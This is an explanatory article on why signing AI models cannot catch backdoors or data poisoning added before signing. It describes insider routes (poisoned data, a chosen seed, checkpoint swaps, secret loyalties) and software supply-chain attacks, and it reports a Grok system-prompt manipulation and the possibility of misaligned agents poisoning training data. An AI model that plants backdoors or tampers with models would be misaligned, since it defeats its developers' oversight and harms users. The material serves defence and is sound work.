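# Backdoors and poisoning inserted before a model is signed

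## What does a signature on a model prove?

A digital signature on an AI model is a short value that the model's publisher computes from the released files with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and if the check succeeds, the files are bit for bit the ones that the key's holder signed. Linux distributions have shipped signed software for decades. Since 2025, a few companies have begun to sign AI models too, because many parties handle a model before it reaches a user and any of them could alter it.

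A signature check detects only changes made after signing. While a model is still with its publisher, someone can plant malicious code in its files, tamper with its training data or edit its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour). The publisher then signs the files, usually without knowing they were altered, and they pass every later signature check.

### From training data to a running model

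A developer first collects examples, often from the open web or other people's datasets, and trains a model on them using a program that adjusts the weights step by step until the model's outputs fit the examples. Often another team then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use, and a third team builds it into an application. These teams may work at different companies, as Google noted when it announced an open-source library for model signing in April 2025. They share models through model hubs, which are online repositories such as Hugging Face and Kaggle.

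When training ends, the program saves the model's weights to disk. To make the model usable, the publisher adds a configuration file that describes its architecture, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units that the model reads), often a chat template (which lays out a conversation as one long text) and sometimes program code. The weights and these files make up the model artifact. The publisher signs the artifact and uploads it to a hub with the signature. A user downloads both, checks the signature and loads the model.

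Publishers differ on when they sign. The chip maker NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, proposes signing earlier, by having the training workflow itself sign each model. Signing early leaves less time for someone to change files between training and release. But even the earliest signature comes after data collection and the last training step.

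### Hashes, keys and logs

Signing software signs a short hash, or digest, of a model's weights rather than the weights themselves, which can take up a hundred gigabytes. A cryptographic hash function computes the hash, which has the same length whatever the size of the input (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties that such a function needs. It must be hard to find an input that produces a given hash, and hard to find two inputs that produce the same hash. The second property, collision resistance, matters for signing because an attacker who could build two files with the same hash could get the harmless one signed and then ship the other. Nobody knows how to do this for SHA-256, so in practice changing even one bit of a file changes its hash.

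*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that a recorded hash shows the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded it, but not whether they were the right bytes to begin with. A hash alone also offers little protection against an intruder at a hub, who can replace both a file and the hash listed beside it.

A signature ties a file's hash to a publisher. The publisher generates a pair of keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. The signing program computes the signature from the hash and the private key. The verifying program takes the file, the signature and the public key, and either accepts or rejects the signature.

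People often lose or leak private keys that they have to keep safe for years. Sigstore's "keyless" signing avoids most of this risk. The signer logs in through an identity provider, and a certificate authority issues a certificate that binds a new key to that identity just long enough to sign one model. The software then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list of signing events. Sigstore presents the log partly as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The log helps only if somebody at the company watches it, and an entry for a backdoored model looks like any other entry.

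A publisher can also sign a provenance attestation, which is a statement about how, where and from what an artifact was built. In the widely used SLSA format (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the attestation lists the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build workflow (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). In October 2023 Google argued that the same format would suit models, with training as the "build" and the training data as one of its "dependencies". A user could then learn which pipeline produced a model and which dataset went in, but not whether that dataset was clean.

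### How the OpenSSF format works

A model artifact can contain dozens of files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, created OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that covers them all with one signature. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signing program hashes every file and writes a manifest, which lists the files with their hashes. It then signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the artifact unchanged. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or Sigstore's keyless method.

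Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers in that separate file. The innermost is the manifest, stored as an in-toto statement. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), this standard record contains one or more subjects (here the files), a type and a claim about the subjects. The middle layer is an envelope that joins the statement to its signature. The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs: a public key or certificate and, for keyless signing, the log entry.

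To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest's list. Red Hat ran the whole procedure on Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model from IBM. Verification succeeded on the signed copy, but failed with the error "Signature mismatch" after one configuration file was deleted. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an attacker could combine properly signed files from different releases into a set that the publisher never put together.

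### The formal statement

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. KeyGen produces a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$. Sign takes $sk$ and a string of bytes $M$, such as a manifest, and returns a signature. Verify takes $pk$, $M$ and a signature, and accepts or rejects. Cryptographers ask two things of them. The first is correctness: for every key pair that KeyGen produces and for every $M$,

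$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\, M,\, \mathrm{Sign}(sk, M)) = \text{accept}.$$

"Every" has no exception for harmful files.

The other requirement is unforgeability. An attacker may know $pk$ and obtain signatures on strings $M_1, \dots, M_q$ of their choice. Even then, no efficient algorithm (one whose running time is at most polynomial in the size of its input) should produce a signature that Verify accepts on any other string, except with negligible probability. So if Verify accepts, the user can infer that somebody with access to $sk$ signed exactly these bytes.

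Let $f_M$ be the function that the model computes, which maps its inputs to its outputs. This function appears in neither requirement. The signing program handles the weights as a string of bytes and never runs the model. The definition of unforgeability also lets the attacker choose strings for the signer to sign, and does not count those strings as forgeries. An attacker who gets the signer to sign a tampered artifact has therefore not committed forgery under this definition.

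In a different scheme, Sign could reject any model with a backdoor, but this would require a reliable test for backdoors. For certain constructions, cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test of a given class can reliably detect the backdoor.

### One model with three histories

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an input feature or condition chosen by the attacker. One way to create a backdoor is data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred spam messages to the training data for a company's spam filter, all containing the phrase "violet stapler" and labelled "legitimate". The trained filter handles everyday mail normally but lets spam through if it contains the phrase. If the attacker sends 1,000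 such messages and 970 arrive, the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's result) is 97%. An attacker can also create a backdoor by editing the model's weights directly.

The release of this filter could go three ways. In history A, nobody interferes. In history B, the attacker poisons the data, and the company signs the backdoored filter without noticing. In history C, the company trains and signs the clean filter, then an intruder at the hub replaces its weights with the backdoored ones from history B and leaves the company's signature in place.

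| History | Backdoor in the downloaded file? | Hashes match the signed manifest? | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean model, signed | No | Yes | Accepts |
| B: model backdoored before signing | Yes | Yes | Accepts |
| C: model altered after signing | Yes | No | Rejects |

The weights in B and C are byte-for-byte identical and have the same effect on the user's mail; only the order of events differs. A failed verification does not prove malice either, because a harmless change after signing, such as a corrected typo in the documentation, would also cause a failure if the manifest covers that file.

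C depends on the company never having signed the backdoored weights. If it had released them with a signature last year and since withdrawn them, the intruder could put back the old files with their old signature, and the check would pass. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, raises this problem for systems that run models on server clusters. If these systems check only the signer's identity, they will accept anything that signer has ever signed, including outdated versions and different models. He proposes that users also specify the model name and, where possible, the version they expect.

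### Which attacks does signing stop?

Google's April 2025 announcement includes a diagram of a single model's supply chain, marking where someone could compromise it. Between stages, an attacker could adjust the weights, change the architecture so that the model behaves differently on special inputs, or hide code in the saved file that runs when the model is loaded. Google proposes signing the model during training and verifying the signature when the model is uploaded to a hub, when it is selected for an application, and before it is used as the starting point for further training. Google judges that this would prevent most of the attacks in the diagram. That seems right for changes made after signing, because neither a hub operator who swaps a model nor an intruder who breaks into the hub can produce the publisher's signature on the replacement.

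Users have to know whose signature to expect. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, a security firm uploaded an edited language model under a near-copy of the original publisher's name. Google wrote that signing makes such attacks detectable, because the model either fails verification or can be traced to the attacker. But a user who misread the name once could misread it again when entering the expected signer's identity.

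Google says its guarantee holds "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy", so it does not cover most attacks that come before signing. Even that condition is arguably too weak, because a perfectly secure training cluster will train a backdoored model if the data are poisoned. Google had been more explicit in its October 2023 post, which listed compromised source control and a compromised training process among the attacks that model signing does not cover. Gan and Ghodsi similarly assume that the parties who sign with their system are secure. But attackers have obtained valid attestations for malicious software releases by taking over a project's release process.

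A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack that gets past signing through templates and metadata files, because publishers commonly sign only the weights, so other files can be edited later. Signing the entire release and verifying all of it when the model runs blocks that attack.

Many people do not run the signed file. To fit a large model on an ordinary computer, they use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits and was usually made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face for GGUF, a popular format for such copies. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly and compare. In a trial on four repositories, they did reproduce seven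 of eight files bit for bit once they supplied two settings that the documentation left out. The person who made the copy could sign it, but Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest one signs a backdoored copy "just as validly". Exact rebuilding would also only show that the copy matches the full-size model, so the comparison would still succeed if that model already had a backdoor.

### Who signs models in 2026?

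NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. The catalogue includes models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on Llama 3.1 shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not what happened to the weights at Meta. NVIDIA has since extended the same format to agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

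IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore under a company identity, though IBM's *Signature verification* still labels the feature experimental. Google tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its own hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity. Signing this way takes no effort, but the signature records only that this account uploaded these files.

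Hugging Face is far larger, with more than two million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), which adds that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. The best measurement of signing there, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), is somewhat old. It found that users signed individual changes to a repository rather than whole models, sometimes with unsigned changes in between, and that only 20.2% of the signatures were in good order.

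Signing a model achieves little if nobody checks the signature, and checking lags behind signing. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares checksums of downloaded files, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the signature check to the user, as a separate series of commands. Kliukovkin also reports that enforcing signature checks at download remains manual, and has proposed building enforcement into KServe, a widely used system for serving models. Computing time is not much of an obstacle if the data is hashed during the download. In his tests on a 140 GB artifact, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added 53%.

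## How can a validly signed release come from an attacker?

On 24 March 2020, SolarWinds signed a new component of Orion, its network-monitoring software. The component contained hidden code that let outsiders run commands on customers' machines. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that SolarWinds signed several updates containing this code between March and May and posted them on its website. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021), testimony from the US government's audit office, estimates that 18,000 customers received the compromised software. Any customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because SolarWinds itself had signed the file.

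Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attackers had probably been inside SolarWinds' systems since September 2019. They planted a tool on the build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* analyses this tool, and SecurityWeek summarises how it worked. The tool checked every second whether the machine was compiling Orion. If so, it swapped one source file for a version containing the hidden code, then put the original back after the build. Developers who read their source code before or after a build would have seen nothing wrong, and SolarWinds signed the finished program with the hidden code in it.

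An attacker's release can get a valid signature in four ways. The attacker can hijack the publisher's build system, steal the publisher's signing key, or tamper with something the publisher builds on, such as a software library or a base model (an existing model that the publisher trains further). Sometimes the publisher is the attacker or gives in to government pressure.

### Stolen keys, and signing without them

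Someone who copies a publisher's private key can sign any file on their own computer, and verification will succeed. The publisher may not notice the theft for months. Once it does, it has to revoke the key, and every user's software has to receive the revocation. Older releases also become suspect unless a trusted timestamp shows that the publisher signed them before the theft.

Publishers can keep the signing key in a hardware device that signs files without ever releasing the key. This stops attackers from copying the key, but an attacker who controls the computer connected to the device can still submit files for it to sign. The device would not have helped SolarWinds either, because the attackers changed its Orion software before the company signed it.

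Sigstore's keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, and it works for automated workflows as well as for people. Many projects build their releases with GitHub Actions, which runs a project's scripts on GitHub's servers. While a script runs, GitHub can issue it a token, a short-lived signed statement that names the repository and the workflow file. Sigstore accepts the token as proof of identity and certifies a temporary key. PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, also accept such tokens as permission to upload a release, which is called trusted publishing.

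An attacker can no longer copy a key and use it for years, but anyone who can run code inside the workflow, or replace the workflow with their own, can obtain a signature in the project's name. This is often a larger group than the people who held the key.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is a popular Python library for training and running image-recognition models. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early December 2024 attackers published four malicious versions, which installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. The attackers used two routes, and PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) shows that these looked different from outside.

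The attackers got their code into the first versions by tampering with a cache, where GitHub Actions keeps files from earlier runs to save time. The project's regular workflow then published the result with provenance attestations. The attackers uploaded the later versions using an API token, a password-like string that permits uploads. The project had probably created the token before adopting trusted publishing and had never revoked it. These later versions had no attestations and did not correspond to anything in the source repository.

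A user who insisted on a valid attestation would therefore have rejected the later versions and installed the earlier ones. The attestations did help PyPI's investigators see at once that the first malicious code had come through the repository or the build rather than a stolen upload token. But users raised the alarm. According to Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, some noticed that the published code differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that the processor was running at 100%. Users could not easily make the first of these checks on a model, because weights have no readable source to compare them with.

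### TanStack and Miasma, 2026

On 11 May 2026 attackers combined a similar cache attack with the theft of a workflow's token. Their target was TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. A post-mortem from SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the attestation format of the same name, sets out three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the trusted repository's privileges.
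2. That code planted files in a cache that the release workflow would later load.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code read the token from the machine's memory and used it to publish malicious packages directly.

The attackers published 84 of these packages. Their attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. The malware was also a worm. It stole credentials from machines that installed it and used them to infect more packages. It reached more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the language-model developer Mistral AI.

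Three weeks later, a variant called Miasma hit Red Hat, which had demonstrated model signing with Sigstore the year before. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says that someone used a compromised GitHub account to push unauthorised changes to the company's repositories. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions of 32 packages, with authentic provenance signatures. The packages are parts of a web interface, and Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) estimates that together they were downloaded about 80,000 times a week.

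BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how attackers published packages from Red Hat's repository even though changes to its main branch required a review. The attackers created temporary branches, which are separate copies of the code inside the same repository, and added their own release workflow to each, in a file with the name that npm expected. By default, npm checks the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch or the file's contents, so it accepted the packages even though one of the branches existed for only about a second.

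BoostSecurity had not seen Red Hat's settings, but inferred from the successful uploads that Red Hat had not turned on an optional restriction by branch. It considers malware on a developer's computer the most likely source of the stolen account. Tenable states more firmly that the credential had been in the logs of such malware for seven weeks.

Microsoft also describes the worm as forging attestations when it spread to further packages. But the worm obtained them through Sigstore, so the signatures were probably genuine even where the signed statements were false.

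### What the transparency log revealed

npm deleted the malicious Red Hat packages, but Sigstore's public log still contains the record of their signing, including the names of the temporary branches. Anyone who compared those names with the branch that Red Hat normally releases from could have spotted the attack. According to BoostSecurity, no check in the publishing process did so, and users' tools typically ask only whether an attestation from the right repository exists.

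The same comparison would have found nothing wrong in the TanStack case, because the branch was correct. The warning sign was in the workflow results, outside the attestations. Both runs that published malicious packages failed, and SLSA estimates that an alert for releases from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours.

| Malicious releases | What the attestation recorded | Would checking it have exposed the attack? |
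|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics, first versions | The regular release workflow | No |
| Ultralytics, later versions | Nothing: no attestation existed | Yes |
| TanStack | The regular workflow on the main branch | No |
| Red Hat (Miasma) | The expected filename on a temporary branch | Yes |

A log helps when an attacker signs from an unusual place and someone knows the usual one. A thief who signs with a stolen ordinary key can avoid detection through the log by never submitting the signature to it, unless users' software rejects signatures that have no log entry.

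All of these attackers tampered with software packages, not model weights, and none of the investigators describes a comparable attack on signed weights. Few signed models are in circulation, so even if no such attack has happened yet, that would be weak evidence of safety. The same method would work on model weights with little change. When a training workflow signs each model automatically, as Sigstore has proposed, an attacker who gets code into that workflow can alter the weights just before they are signed.

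### Isolated builds and second approvers

SLSA grades build systems by level. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the attestation. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's secrets (such as the signing key) or otherwise influence a later build. Tenable wrote that Miasma had defeated Level 3, the highest grade. SLSA denies that the similar TanStack attack did so. npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2, and a platform that met the Level 3 requirements would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its requirements are explicit on this point, and the TanStack attack violated all three of the isolation requirements above.

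Isolation is meant only to ensure that the platform faithfully turns the given source into a package, whatever that source contains. In the Red Hat attack, the intruders supplied the workflow, so even a perfectly isolated platform would have run it and produced an accurate attestation. Isolation between builds also fails when attackers control the build machines, as they did at SolarWinds. GitHub's current route to Level 3 has projects call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so whoever controls the shared workflow becomes the new target.

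Independent rebuilding closes part of this gap. Another party builds the same source on separate machines, and if builds are reproducible, a tampered original will differ from the rebuilt copy. For a large model, this would mean repeating the training run at similar cost and reproducing the weights bit for bit. Even then, if a backdoor came from the shared training data, both copies would contain it.

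Publishers can also require a person to approve each release. npm can now hold a release until a maintainer confirms it with a second login factor, and BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped Miasma's automated uploads. But the feature is optional, and BoostSecurity expects few maintainers to enable it. One approver may not be enough, since malware on that person's computer could also capture the confirmation. Requiring two people to approve from separate machines means an attacker must compromise both machines, but many open-source projects have only one maintainer.

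More approvers help only if they can recognise a bad release. A reviewer might well notice a strange twenty-line workflow. At SolarWinds, the source code looked normal whenever a person read it, so ten reviewers would probably have approved it as readily as one. Approvers of a model can confirm that the company planned the release and that the hash matches the output of the intended training run, but they cannot find a backdoor by reading billions of weights.

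### Compromised dependencies and base models

A publisher with well-protected keys and build machines can still sign an attacker's work if it builds on something already compromised. Training programs use many outside libraries, and code in any of them usually runs with the same access as the training program, including access to the unsigned weights. The Ultralytics attackers used their code to mine cryptocurrency, but on a training machine it could have altered a model instead.

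Miasma's code ran as soon as npm installed an infected package, before anyone used the package. Microsoft found that the code mainly targeted automated build machines, where it searched memory for credentials. A compromised package from one company can therefore let an attacker hijack the build system of another company that installs it.

The usual defence is to pin dependencies, which means accepting only exact versions with known hashes. Pinning keeps out malicious updates, but not a version that was already malicious when the publisher chose it. Publishers can also block scripts that run during installation. Red Hat says that its process strips such scripts from packages before they reach its web console, and that it released no new version of the console while the malicious packages were available.

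A backdoor can also enter a signed release through its base model. A company may download a base model, verify its signature, fine-tune it and sign the result. If the base model contained a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, the company has now signed the backdoor too. If each release's provenance attestation records the base model's hash, the company can at least find every release built on that model once someone discovers the backdoor.

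### A malicious or pressured publisher

None of these protections applies when the publisher wants the harmful behaviour, or when a government compels the publisher to include it. The publisher then signs the release with its own key, on its own build system, with every approval in place. An employee who misuses legitimate access can achieve much the same result without the company's knowledge.

Outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether a publisher planted a behaviour on purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its language model R1 in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike measured whether politically sensitive words in a prompt affect the security of the code R1 writes. CrowdStrike ran the full model itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not influence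 the results.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of R1's opening instructions. One version told R1 that it was generating code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. None of the additions was relevant to the task. The researchers sent every combination five times, 30,250 prompts in all, and had another language model rate the security of each answer. A person also rated 85 of the answers, and the rating model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

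Without any additions to its instructions, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. With 250 answers per version, chance alone can shift such a figure by about five points in either direction, and because this was the most striking of 121 results, it probably overstates the real effect. The evidence for a pattern goes beyond this result, since CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

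In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application with several of these topics in the prompt. R1 delivered a working site with a signup form and an administrator's page, but it never built a check on who was using the site, so anyone could open that page. Every repetition had severe flaws, and in 35% of them R1 protected the stored passwords badly or not at all. The flaws were much milder when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website.

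R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, but R1 then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike had added no filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. That training could have taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, and the association could have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training aimed at one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks. If this explanation is right, nobody chose the trigger words, so R1 has no backdoor in the strict sense, but users who mention Tibet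 still get worse code.

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by further training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases, often more strongly. Llama's signed weights could have been clean, because the biases came from R1's answers. CrowdStrike says it does not know enough about how DeepSeek trained R1 to judge whether the company intended any of them.

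## What could an insider change before signing?

Employees who choose data, write training code or prepare files for release can each make a harmful change to a model through their ordinary work, without a stolen password or a hijacked build system. The company then signs the changed model.

A random seed is the number from which a training program derives its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Reward or preference data are judgements of a model's answers that teach the model what kind of answer to give. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The last checkpoint often must be converted before release, for instance into fewer files or less precise numbers. The traces below depend on the company keeping ordinary records, such as a version history of its code.

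| Access point | What an insider could do | Trace | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Add poisoned examples or weaken the filter against them | The examples, and a new version of the dataset or filter | Data team, auditors |
| Training code | Add code that alters data or weights during training | An entry in the code's history | Code reviewers |
| Random seed | Pick a seed that suits the attack | One number in the run's settings | Practically nobody |
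| Reward or preference data | Rate harmful answers as good in chosen situations | The ratings, in a private dataset | The team that runs this stage |
| Saved checkpoints | Edit or replace the weights | A changed hash, if someone recorded the original | Whoever loads the checkpoint next |
| Conversion to the release format | Alter weights while rewriting them | A file that an honest conversion would not produce | Anyone who repeats the conversion |
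| Choice of file to sign | Submit a different model | A hash that does not match the approved file | Whoever approves the release |

In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe training data as the main route for tampering with a model. An insider can study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them, while an outsider who plants text on the web has to hope it gets through. Insiders can also reach the mostly private data used in later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the web.

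The history of the training code is a reliable record only if the company's machines run no other training code. If researchers are also allowed to run private copies, an insider can make the change in one of those. Changing the random seed leaves the least evidence, because no value looks more suspicious than another. For certain kinds of model, an attacker who controls only the random choices can plant a backdoor.

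Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct edits to weights, because they expect developers to notice them. Setting many weights to zero is easy to spot, and adding random noise raises the loss, a measure of the model's errors that developers record at each checkpoint. Both edits damage the whole model, whereas a small edit that affects only one rare input could leave the average loss almost unchanged. In an earlier essay, Banerjee suspected that some developers move too fast to compare the loss between checkpoints at all.

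They are more concerned about a model swap, in which the insider trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the real one. The defence is to sign every checkpoint and verify it before the next stage begins. This does not help during a training run, when the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. It also does not cover conversion, because an honest conversion changes the hash too. To check a conversion, a colleague would have to repeat it with the same software and settings, as Liu and Tsai did with quantized copies.

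### ByteDance and Grok

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of an AI model. It confirmed this in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, reports that the intern worked in the advertising technology team. Lv, in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, reports that the intern used malicious code. Futurism quotes the company as saying the interference affected a research project, but not its commercial projects or large models. A headline in Fortune, above Rogelberg's (2024) report, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gave the damage as $10 million. ByteDance called the online reports of losses exaggerated.

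Most of these details come from ByteDance, which had reason to play the incident down. They describe someone disrupting training, with no suggestion of hidden behaviour in a finished model. Still, a junior employee managed to interfere with training jobs at one of the world's largest technology companies. Disruption also attracts attention that a backdoor would not, because someone planting a backdoor wants the training run to succeed.

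The second case involved a finished product. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly told users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. According to xAI's statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised additional checks and began to publish its system prompts, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The Decoder's *xAI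 reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

According to xAI, the change affected Grok's instructions but not its weights, so a signature on the weights would have remained valid. The change was easy to notice because the topic appeared in Grok's replies in unrelated conversations. An instruction triggered only by a rare phrase might have lasted much longer.

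### Tampering and theft

Security engineers distinguish the confidentiality of data (no unauthorised person can read it) from its integrity (no unauthorised person has changed it). Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI developers need a separate effort to protect integrity. The think tank RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for tampering.

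The argument seems right. A thief has to get the weights out of the company, so the company can watch for large transfers, but an employee who poisons a dataset or edits a checkpoint takes nothing out. Tampering also matters just as much when a publisher gives its weights away, as with most of the models on public hubs, even though theft of the released weights no longer does.

The two efforts share some tools, such as strict limits on access. Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep their data filters secret, since attackers who understand a filter can get around it. They suggest splitting the work among teams so that few people know the whole filter, but concede that this could make the filters worse and concentrate power in those few.

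They also divide attacks on integrity by purpose into sabotage, which makes a model worse, for example less capable or slower, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The ByteDance intern's interference was closer to sabotage. Developers can often detect sabotage with standard performance tests, although Banerjee notes that some damage does not show up in such tests and that its source can be hard to find. Subversion can give a model a general political slant, which evaluators can find by asking it many political questions, or a backdoor.

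The most ambitious change an insider could make is to give the model a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign state or an executive of the company that made the model. A narrow loyalty could be an ordinary backdoor with one trigger and one fixed action, while a model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose how to act on them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a hypothetical case in which military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the leader of the project that built them.

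Executives are a particular concern because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence the reviews meant to catch them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) identifies the end of training as the best time to add a loyalty, because later training could erase it. If the publisher signs the model at release, this is also the last stage before the signature.

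No successful case of a planted loyalty is publicly known, and the evidence so far consists of laboratory models and one ambiguous incident. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained open models to favour a principal under specific conditions. It also covers a July 2025 incident in which Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was not a secret loyalty as the summary defines the term, because nobody caused it on purpose.

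The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Banerjee observes that few examples of states sabotaging each other's technology are public either, perhaps because the most successful operations stay secret. A better reason for scepticism is that the attack is difficult. Banerjee expects that a single researcher could not instil a dangerous loyalty without substantial help from AI, and he and Aarne think current models lack the abilities that a broad loyalty requires. A model trained to favour North Korea's leader on a few topics might also learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which evaluators would notice more easily. The experiments Banerjee cites did not run into this problem, but they involved narrow loyalties. For now, an insider's most practical option is a simple backdoor.

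### AI agents as insiders

AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision, now do much of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), puts the share above 90% by November. Agents at leading companies also generate and filter training data and supply reward signals, so they have access to several of the points in the table.

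People check little of AI agents' work for safety. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of that work a week, and staff review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that those 50 are at most 0.0001% of all transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform. The estimate covers only dedicated safety review, so engineers may read more of the code during their work.

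An agent could tamper with a model because an employee told it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), which examines Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm. Two of these are putting backdoors into code to help future misaligned models and poisoning future models' training data. Anthropic assessed both again in its report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to NDTV (2026), Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

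### Approvals, logs and rebuilding

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies require more than one person to authorise changes to datasets, updates to data filters and the deployment of a model. Someone should also verify independently that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. The same authorisation rule, applied to signing, would stop a lone insider from swapping the file at the last moment. It would not protect against a backdoor already in the approved checkpoint, two insiders working together, or an executive with the power to waive the rule. The rule also has to cover every route to the model. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and someone got around it.

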